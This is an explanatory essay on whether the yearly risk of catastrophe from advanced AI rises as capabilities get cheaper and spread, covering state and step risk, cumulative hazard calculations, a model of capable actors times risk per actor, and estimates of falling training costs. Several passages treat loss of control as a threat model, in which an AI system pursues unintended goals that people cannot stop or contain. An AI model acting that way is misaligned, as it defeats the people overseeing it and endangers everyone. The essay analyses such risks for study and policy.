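# Does the yearly risk from advanced AI rise as AI gets cheaper and spreads?

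## What does it mean for the yearly risk from AI to be constant or rising?

Some researchers and AI developers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Broadly, there are two ways to deal with this danger. People can contain dangerous systems year after year, or somebody can take one large gamble in the hope of ending the danger for good, typically by building a system that is far more capable than any human and reliably on humanity's side. Comparing the two requires estimates of how likely the gamble is to go wrong and how likely containment is to fail in any given year. Comparisons often treat the yearly figure as fixed, which may be a mistake, because a capability that one company has today may in ten years be cheap enough for thousands of groups. If the yearly risk rises as a result, the total risk over many years will be higher than a fixed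 figure implies.

Indefinite management means living with dangerous AI capabilities and containing them with no planned end. For example, a treaty might forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size. Inspectors would count the specialised chips in data centres, companies that sell synthetic DNA would check their orders, and developers would watch their own systems for signs of sabotage. This work would have to continue every year. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) discusses two such arrangements: a lasting ban on research that makes AI more capable, and lasting oversight that detects and disables any system that aims to destroy humanity. Because the paper considers a span of thousands of years, it requires the ban to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody with the power to break it comes to want to.

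A one-time exit is a single risky move that would end or nearly end the yearly risk if it succeeded. The usual candidate is building an aligned superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field and has goals compatible with human ones. Suppose one developer switches on a system intended to fit that description. If the alignment work was good, the system stops other dangerous projects and builds defences against engineered plagues, so inspections are no longer needed. If the work was bad, catastrophe soon follows. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that total risk then stops growing in either case, because the catastrophe has already happened or the system can prevent later ones. This result follows from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, which is assumed to be harmless and able to remove every other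 danger. A real system might fall short of the definition and leave some yearly risk.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this contrast its standard terms in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up with the time spent there. A step risk (or transition risk) comes from moving from one situation to another and ends once the move is over. In Bostrom's examples, a soldier who keeps looking over the parapet runs a state risk from snipers, while a soldier who crosses a minefield runs a step risk, and running across twice as fast does not halve it.

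The two kinds of risk differ in how urgently they need to be dealt with. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. There is therefore always some reason to eliminate a state risk early. The same isn't true of a step risk, where waiting may well help if people use the time to prepare. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's whole future. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, summed up the practical upshot as meeting state risks as fast as possible and managing transition, or step, risks as sustainably as possible.

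Citing Ord, the EA Forum entry also concludes that most of the danger ahead lies in transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, human-made risks are mostly step risks, and human-made risks are much larger. Ord's figures, which McAleese reports, strongly support the claim about size. They put the risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 this century. The claim that human-made risks are mostly step risks is weaker. Nuclear weapons are human-made, but the risk from them has lasted for as long as states have kept them, and Bostrom counts nuclear war between rival states as a state risk. Dangerous AI that had to be managed indefinitely would resemble the nuclear case. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risk of the pre-AI situation to be low compared with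 the step risk from AI, but that judgement concerned a world in which nobody yet had the dangerous systems.

AI probably carries both state risk and step risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading AI developer with a separate term for each. State risk accumulates every month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how quickly. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk without changing the step risk. A complete pause removes the step risk while the pause lasts, but the state risk continues.

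If the world manages AI indefinitely but lets the frontier (the most capable systems in existence) advance slowly, each year carries some risk from waiting and some from steps to more capable systems. The yearly risk has to include both, and over decades a long series of small steps is hard to distinguish from a state risk.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Because the catastrophe can happen only once, a hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to about a 39 percent chance over fifty years, rather than 50 percent.

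The correct way to combine risk across years is to sum the hazards first and then convert the total to a probability. If h(t) is the hazard at time t, the cumulative hazard H is the area under h(t) over the period. The chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is exp(−H), so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The exponential appears because each short interval removes a small fraction of the remaining chance of survival. When H is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. When H is large, the two differ widely, because H can grow without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

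Suppose three paths all start at a hazard of 1 percent a year. The hazard stays constant on the first, doubles every ten years on the second, and halves every ten years on the third. These paths are illustrations, because nobody has measured the yearly risk from AI, and 1 percent is just a convenient starting value. After T years, H is 0.01 × T on the constant path, 0.144 × (2^(T/10) − 1) on the doubling path, and 0.144 × (1 − 2^(−T/10)) on the halving path, where 0.144 is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2.

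| Path (illustration) | Hazard at year 50 | Catastrophe within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% a year | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| Doubling every ten years | 32% a year | 13% | 64% | 99% |
| Halving every ten years | 0.03% a year | 7% | 12% | 13% |

After ten years the paths are still close together. After fifty they describe different worlds. The constant path reaches even odds of catastrophe after about 69 years and the doubling path after about 25. The halving path never gets there. Its cumulative hazard approaches 0.144 and stops, so the total probability never exceeds about 13 percent, however long it runs. (That is also what the doubling path uses up in its first decade.)

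Even a linear rise in the hazard can make catastrophe likely. If the hazard started at 1 percent a year and rose steadily by one percentage point every ten years, the probability of catastrophe within fifty years would be about 83 percent. The hazard could also rise and fall. Cappelen and colleagues expect more dangerous periods to alternate with safer ones, because new capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them. The overall probability depends only on the sum of the hazard over time, so a few bad years can outweigh many good ones: forty-five years at 0.1 percent and five years at 10 percent give a probability of about 42 percent, slightly higher than fifty years at a steady 1 percent.

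Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state that civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely if, and only if, the cumulative hazard (the yearly risk added up over all future time) is finite. Any constant risk above zero fails this test. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 63 percent. Even a falling risk can fail if it falls too slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/t. Ord calls the condition worth aiming at "existential security". According to *What is existential security?*, a post on the EA Forum, this requires the yearly risk either to trend downwards indefinitely or to be extremely low and roughly stable. The second option does not strictly pass Trammell and Aschenbrenner's test, but a low enough risk can make survival likely for longer than anyone now plans for.

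### Which catastrophes?

The formula assumes that the event can happen only once, or at least that the earlier calculation no longer applies after it happens. Writers define this event differently. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of humanity's ability to make meaningful choices, while Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The yearly risk discussed here has three main sources.

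One source of risk is deliberate misuse, in which a person, group or state uses an AI system to design a pathogen, for example, or to wreck the systems a society depends on. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. The last is war, which AI might make more likely even if it fires no weapons itself. Much public argument concerns only loss of control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and because the narrow focus leads people who find a rogue AI implausible to wrongly dismiss the whole risk. The post *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid change would give states more reasons, both rational and irrational, to start a war. It argues in part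 that many commitments between states now hold only because the states expect to keep dealing with each other.

The hazards from separate causes add up, but they need not move together. In the long run the fastest-growing hazard determines the trend in the total, even if it began as one of the smallest. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord 2024) reports that in the few years after *The Precipice* appeared, the outlook for climate change improved while the risk of nuclear war rose with the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. The three AI hazards could diverge in the same way. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that misuse starts at 0.2 percent a year and doubles every ten years, that loss of control starts at 0.6 percent and halves every ten years, and that war stays at 0.2 percent. The total falls from 1 percent to 0.9 percent over the first decade, and an observer at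 that point might conclude that things were improving. By year fifty the total is above 6 percent a year, nearly all of it from misuse, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the fifty years is about 66 percent.

The parts of the risk overlap, so adding them can count the same harm twice. War between great powers, for example, also makes other disasters more likely. Ord told Fitch that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk over the coming century. That tenth includes harm that could also be counted under misuse or loss of control.

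### Why do so many people assume a constant hazard?

People assume a constant yearly risk mostly because it is simple. One number sets the risk for every future year, and the chance of survival falls exponentially, like the amount left of a radioactive sample. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) starts from this model before adding complications such as correlated risks and transitions. The table shows that the assumption makes little difference to a rough comparison over five or ten years.

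The other reason is that no data show whether the yearly risk is constant, rising or falling. Ord remarked to Fitch that measuring a 1 percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten bad outcomes, and for existential catastrophe the number of past outcomes is necessarily zero. On all three example paths, the first decade will most likely pass without a catastrophe, with a probability of 87 percent on the doubling path and 93 percent on the halving path. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the halving path over the doubling path by a factor of only 1.07. Expert estimates don't show how the risk changes over time either, because they usually give only a total. Ord's estimate of 10 percent for AI this century is equally consistent with a steady risk of about 0.1 percent a year and with almost no risk for decades followed by a spike.

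A constant hazard is a default assumption that people easily mistake for a neutral one. A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that constant risk guarantees human extinction at some point, which is a strong conclusion to build into an assumption made for convenience. Part of the problem is treating the hazard as known. Suppose someone thinks the true hazard is fixed forever and equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a year. Their best estimate today is 1 percent. After fifty years without a catastrophe, their estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent even if the world has become no safer, because such a long period without one is more likely if the true hazard is zero.

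Economic models that let the hazard vary give it quite different shapes. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of two competing firms, the hazard depends on how far the frontier has advanced, and further advances never lower it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has one version in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year, and another in which it rises but levels off at a ceiling. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises and then falls, because a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. All of these curves follow from the modellers' assumptions about growth and policy, and none is based on a measured hazard.

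Trammell and Aschenbrenner also derive a constant hazard instead of assuming one. In the simplest form of their model, the hazard depends only on the state of technology, so a world that stopped developing would keep its present hazard forever and eventually suffer a catastrophe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they criticise a growing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. For the hazard to stay constant in this way, all technology has to stop changing, not just the technology at the frontier. They list a widespread ability to engineer pathogens among the features that can make a state of technology dangerous, and such an ability can keep spreading long after the people who first had it stop improving it.

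## Why would cheaper AI raise the yearly risk?

The main argument for a rising yearly risk is that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time, so more people can afford it. If the capability is dangerous, everyone who has it adds some chance of catastrophe in a given year, through malice or by mistake. The yearly risk therefore grows with the number of capable actors, meaning the states, companies, groups and individuals able to build, obtain or run a system with that capability. This is true even if nobody becomes more reckless and the capability doesn't improve.

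The argument could fail if a lower price attracts few new users, if the new users are less dangerous than the old ones, or if protections improve quickly enough to offset the added risk.

### Access and performance

Training an AI model takes a very large amount of computation, or "compute". In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give two reasons why training is getting cheaper. Better hardware provides more compute per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard set of images fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

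Cheaper AI has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so actors who could not afford it before now can. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so every actor reaches a higher level, and the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before.

The main example in Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* has a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed yearly budget. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. The large investor has already found a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the company reaches X, and is far beyond X by the time the individual does. Heim and Pilz expect only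 a short "critical period" before many poorer groups can reproduce a new capability.

The access effect raises the yearly risk from existing capabilities because it lets more actors use them. It is less clear whether the performance effect raises or lowers the risk. It creates new dangerous capabilities, which only a few developers have at first, but it also keeps those developers ahead of everyone else, and they can use their lead for defence. For example, they might use a stronger model to find flaws in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse one.

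The lead can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, the followers' models will become as good as the leaders', though the leaders could still run more copies.

The model starts from simplifying assumptions, which the paper then relaxes one at a time. It assumes that leaders hold their spending constant, but AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leaders also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. Both widen the gap between leaders and followers, but only the secrecy slows followers down. The assumption that matters most for the hazard is that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice they can also steal a model, pay for access to one, or download an open-weight model, whose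 parameters anyone can copy and modify. Publishing a model's weights reduces the price of its capabilities from the cost of training it to the cost of running it, and the developer cannot undo this. The number of capable actors can therefore jump in a day, long before the same people could have afforded to train such a model.

Some dangerous capabilities may be available to many actors from the start, not just to rich developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues mention that similar biological tools might help people develop weapons.

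### The number of actors times the chance per actor

A small model makes the argument precise enough to test. Let N be the number of capable actors and p the chance per year that any one of them causes a catastrophe. As long as the result is small, the hazard is

h = N × p.

The number of actors, N, can be modeled as N = N₀ × (c/c₀)^(−a), where c is the cost of the capability and N₀ and c₀ are the starting values. The exponent a measures how strongly the number of actors responds to a change in cost. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold fall in cost multiplies the number of actors by ten. This power law would hold if the budgets of potential actors also followed a power law, with many small budgets for every large one.

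Suppose five actors start with the capability, each has a 0.01 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a is 0.5, and costs fall by a factor of three each year. These numbers are illustrative and chosen for convenience.

| Year (illustration) | Cost, relative to the start | Capable actors | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.05% a year |
| 1 | 1/3 | 9 | 0.09% a year |
| 3 | 1/27 | 26 | 0.26% a year |
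| 5 | 1/243 | 78 | 0.78% a year |
| 10 | 1/59,049 | 1,215 | 12% a year |

The number of actors grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, every year, and the hazard doubles roughly every fifteen months. The chance of a catastrophe is 1.3 percent in the first five years and about 20 percent in the first ten, and it reaches 50 percent after about twelve years. If the hazard had stayed at its starting value, the ten-year chance would have been 0.5 percent.

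For the hazard to stay flat, p has to fall as fast as N grows. In this example, protections must cut the chance per actor by 1 − 1/√3, or about 42 percent, every year. In general, if costs fall by a factor of r each year, the required cut is 1 − r^(−a):

| Yearly fall in cost | Cut in p needed if a = 0.25 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16% a year | 29% a year | 50% a year |
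| Threefold | 24% a year | 42% a year | 67% a year |
| Tenfold | 44% a year | 68% a year | 90% a year |

To hold the hazard steady, p has to keep falling for as long as costs keep falling. A single measure that permanently halves p, such as a new screening system, delays the rise in the hazard by fifteen months in the example but doesn't change its growth rate. Holding the hazard steady for ten years would require cutting p to 1/243 of its starting value. If protections cut p by only 20 percent a year, the hazard still grows by 39 percent a year. The alternative is to keep N down by controlling who can get the chips or the models.

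The value of a is a guess, and the results are very sensitive to it. The hazard in year five is 0.2 percent a year if a is 0.25, and 12 percent if a is 1. One reason to expect a low value is that, as Pilz and colleagues note, a large training run is a difficult engineering project that needs talented researchers, so many organisations that could pay for one could not carry it out. This barrier should matter less for older capabilities, once the methods are widely known, and it matters much less for somebody who only wants to run a model that others have trained.

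### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that dangerous power gets easier to acquire predates the current generation of AI. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) joked that under a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every year and a half. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a regular pace. His serious point was that more computing power reduces the theoretical understanding needed to build an AI but doesn't help make it safe.

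Taken literally, the joke gives another formula for N, based on intelligence instead of money. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the threshold started at 160, about 250,000 people in a world of eight billion would be above it. Fifteen years later the threshold would be 150, and about 3.4 million people would be above it, roughly 14 times as many. A fall from 130 to 120 would multiply the number by only four, because each ten-point drop multiplies it by less than the one before. A falling threshold can therefore make N rise steeply at first, then more slowly long before everybody is above it.

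*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) also arrived at the formula N × p, by asking how long a technological civilisation lasts. Astronomers need that number to estimate how many other civilisations might be sending signals. Only a few people have ever had the power to end civilisation, and Sotos worried that biotechnology could give it to thousands or millions. In the model, E entities have that power, and each has a yearly chance P of ending civilisation, deliberately or by accident. If the entities act independently, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, the median is about 700 years with a thousand entities and about eight months with a million.

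Sotos also let E grow. If a civilisation's median survival time is 600 years at constant E, it falls to less than 200 years when E rises by 1 percent a year. The number of actors in the AI example above grows by 73 percent a year, so growth dominates the result almost immediately.

Neither calculation explains why p should be above zero for ordinary people, hardly any of whom want to destroy the world. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. More exactly, if technological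 development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have this wide range of motives.

His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states had bombs when he wrote. In the imagined world, governments might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but the secret would eventually get out, and some of the many people able to build a bomb would use one, perhaps out of hatred or delusion, for extortion, or to see what would happen.

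Bostrom also separates how easy an attack is from how much damage it does. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make a small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

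The formula N × p fits the pathogen, where one success is enough, but not the bombs, because it would take many of them to bring down a civilisation. Suppose civilisation could survive 99 independent attacks in a year but not 100. With an average of 70 attacks a year, the chance of reaching 100 is below 0.1 percent. One more year of growth at 73 percent raises the average to 121 and the chance to more than 95 percent. A threat of this kind could look manageable until shortly before it became unmanageable, although 70 attacks a year would be a clear warning.

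Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His definition of devastation also covers events less severe than the irreversible catastrophes that concern most writers on AI risk. It includes the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. This is a fair challenge to the claim that wider access to a technology always raises the harm. Many people have had access to bombs and poisons for a long time, so if the claim were true, the trend should be measurable. The objection is weaker for a capability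 that is too new to have produced such data, or so destructive that its first use would leave no chance to observe a trend.

### Does every new actor add the same risk?

The small model relies on three doubtful assumptions: the actors' failures are independent, the supply of new actors never runs out, and the thousandth actor is as dangerous as the first. Some of the resulting errors would make the estimated risk too high, and others would make it too low.

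If many actors run copies of the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. In the extreme case, either every actor fails in a given year or none does, and the hazard is p however many actors there are. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose half of each actor's 0.01 percent comes from a shared flaw and half from its own conduct. The hazard in year five is then 0.39 percent a year instead of 0.78 percent, but it still grows about thirteenfold in five years because the total risk from actors' own conduct grows with N.

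Other links between actors raise the risk further. Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea, so one incident that civilisation survives could raise p for everyone. Pilz and colleagues argue that coordination gets harder as the number of actors grows. Five developers might be able to agree to test their models before release, but that probably wouldn't work with seventy-eight. If so, p rises with N, and the hazard grows faster than N.

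The number of actors with the capability must stop growing eventually. Suppose that only 200 groups in the world would ever want it. In the example, they all have it before the end of the seventh year, and the hazard then stays constant at 2 percent a year, forty times its starting level. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half within another 35 years.

The performance effect can also keep the total hazard rising after the hazard from each capability has leveled off. If a new dangerous capability appears at the frontier every two years and the hazard from each levels off at 2 percent a year, the total rises by about one percentage point a year for as long as the frontier keeps advancing. This assumes that the hazards add up and that protections don't improve. The rise is linear rather than exponential. Freezing the frontier would stop it, but only after existing capabilities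 had finished spreading.

As AI gets cheaper, the risk of deliberate attacks might level off early. The people who most want to cause a catastrophe are not necessarily the poorest, and a well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo could buy the AI it needed before individuals could afford it. Further price cuts would then mostly give access to people with no interest in mass murder. But Bostrom thinks that almost any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause a catastrophe. If that chance were one in a million per year and ten million people had the means, there would be about ten attempts a year.

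Later actors may be more dangerous than the first ones, though this is largely a matter of judgement. The case for thinking so is that the first developers of a powerful model are large, visible companies with reputations to protect and governments watching them, while those who follow are more varied and harder to watch. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. As algorithms improve, a model with the same dangerous capability can be trained with less compute and fall below the threshold. Regulators may then never notice the actor behind it, who would have little reason to fear them.

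There are also reasons to expect later actors to be safer. The first developer of a capability doesn't know what it has built and may be racing a rival. Later developers can learn from its accidents, and later attackers may face defences that did not exist at the start.

The formula also works when actors have different chances, because only the average p matters. If the original five keep their 0.01 percent and every newcomer has 0.03 percent, the hazard in year five is 2.2 percent a year. If every newcomer has 0.003 percent, it is 0.27 percent a year. The hazard rises in both cases because newcomers can only add to the total unless their presence makes someone else safer, and their average chance determines how fast it rises.

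### Misuse and loss of control

For misuse, N counts everyone who can run the system, and p is tiny for nearly all of them. For loss of control, N counts only the people who train a powerful system, modify one or give it wide freedom to act. This group is much smaller, and p is the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe by mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, and was more worried about people who are wrong about what the button does. A developer who mistakenly believes that a system is safe is one of those people. The apocalyptic residual may be one person in a million, whereas overconfidence is common, so a few dozen extra developers could add as much risk as millions of extra users.

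More developers means more chances that one of them builds an uncontrolled system. Yudkowsky compared the worst case to dealing cards from a deck, where whoever keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. If a single project can destroy the world and nobody can stop it, every developer has to be careful.

He also described the opposite case, in which the first system past some threshold determines the outcome for everyone, good or bad, and later developers add no risk. The risk then depends on how careful the first developer to get there is, not on the sum of every developer's risk. The number of developers in the race still matters, because a crowded race may favour a careless winner. In this case loss of control is a step risk, and the small model doesn't apply to it.

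The effect of having more developers also depends on what people know about controlling such systems. If nobody knows how to control them, the first developer to build one will probably fail, and no second developer will get the chance to build another, so the number of developers matters little. If a reliable method exists and adds no expense or delay, the hundredth developer adds little risk. Extra developers add the most risk when a method exists but is expensive or slow and some of them skip it.

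People also disagree about whether the danger depends on a system's absolute capability or on its capability relative to everything around it. Suppose a small company loses control of a model that matches what the leading developers had three years earlier. If absolute capability matters, the model is as dangerous as it would have been then, and the access effect raises the hazard from loss of control just as it does for misuse. If relative capability matters, newer frontier systems could find and contain the model, and most of the hazard would still come from the leading developers. The second view is more plausible for a system that has to overcome defenders than for one that only has to release a pathogen.

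Misuse and loss of control depend on different actors, so a policy can lower one risk and leave the other high. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use their own judgement to rate the risks in several possible futures. They rate both misuse and loss of control as high if private companies continue with little regulation. In that future they expect highly capable models to be openly released, which they think would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. If the US government instead takes over development and races to stay ahead, they rate misuse as low because fewer people have access. They still rate loss of control as high, because the project would be rushing to build systems it may not be able to control, and they rate the risk of war as high, up from medium in the first future.

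## How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall?

How fast the number of capable actors grows depends heavily on how much cheaper a capability gets each year. In the small model, whose numbers are all illustrative, a threefold yearly fall in cost raised the hazard from 0.05 to 0.78 percent a year within five years. A tenfold yearly fall would raise it to about 16 percent if the other numbers stayed the same. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than threefold to well above tenfold, but they don't all measure the same thing.

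The cost of training a model is the amount of compute it takes, divided by the amount of compute a dollar buys. Someone who already has the model pays only to run it, and that price follows a separate trend.

### Chips

AI chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The price of a fixed amount of computation therefore falls by about a third a year. Epoch AI derives the figure from the sales and prices of 24 chips between 2023 and the end of 2025, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

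These figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets. A small group would more likely rent its chips and pay a cloud company's profit margin, which the figures leave out, so its costs could fall faster or slower. But chips are not the main reason capabilities get cheaper. At 49 percent a year, better chips alone would take about 17 years to make a capability a thousand times cheaper.

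### Training compute

To measure how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a capability, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks (standard tests of capability) become uninformative once models answer nearly every question correctly. Anson Ho, who surveyed estimates of this rate for Epoch AI in February 2026, thinks this shortage of good data is the biggest reason the estimates are so uncertain.

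One method is to choose a test score and fit a line through the models that successively reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of the line gives the catch-up progress at that score. Ho's survey lists an analysis of this kind with a median of 16 times a year. It covers models from March 2023 to September 2025 and measures capability with an average of ten benchmarks.

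The results vary a lot between scores. At a score of 20, roughly the level of the original GPT-4, eight models set records and the compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. At 30 it fell by a factor of 17 a year. At 45 it apparently fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, which can't be a real rate of progress. xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach 45, took an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less, and the difference counts as a week's progress in the fitted line. Without Grok 3, the rate is still a factor of about 3,000 a year, from a line that covers less than seven months. The average across scores, with more weight on those with more data, is a factor of about 60 a year.

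A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it needs more computation for each question.

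One critic argued that the line-fitting result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The critic said the developers of these models had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any efficient model that matched them would look like a huge advance. When the analyst repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the objection.

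The critic still thought the figures were too high, for three other reasons. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. But the critic agreed that an estimate of a 3-fold fall per year was too low, and predicted that cost would fall about 13-fold over the following year on the same measure. The analyst expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

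Other researchers fit an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

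Estimating k required families of models that a single developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This estimate is fragile because a small change in k has a large effect on the exponential. The estimate is about 4 times a year using Llama 2 alone and about 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1 to 50.

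The best-known estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, is a factor of about 3 a year. They also used a statistical model, with data on language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a lot from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In his survey, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and discusses Parker Whitfill's argument that progress may have been up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

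Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He believes the yearly factor is at least in the range of several times mainly because the results of quite different methods are all consistent with that.

Some of the disagreement comes from which models each analysis includes. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves out models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, to isolate the effect of better methods, while the line-fitting analysis includes them. Including them makes sense for questions about diffusion, since an actor who wants a capability will use whatever shortcuts are available. The rate also depends on the choice of frontier. In *A Rosetta Stone*, it is 6 times a year for the most capable models and about 9 for the models with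 the best algorithms and data, whatever their size.

### Do small developers get the same gains?

If methods became 10 times more efficient every year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains came from. They trained small language models, replaced newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements from other papers brought the total to less than a hundredfold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

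Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from improvements that help only at large scale. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and got a Transformer advantage of about 350-fold.

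A further 3.7-fold gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain that the paper reconstructs, which is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The total is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

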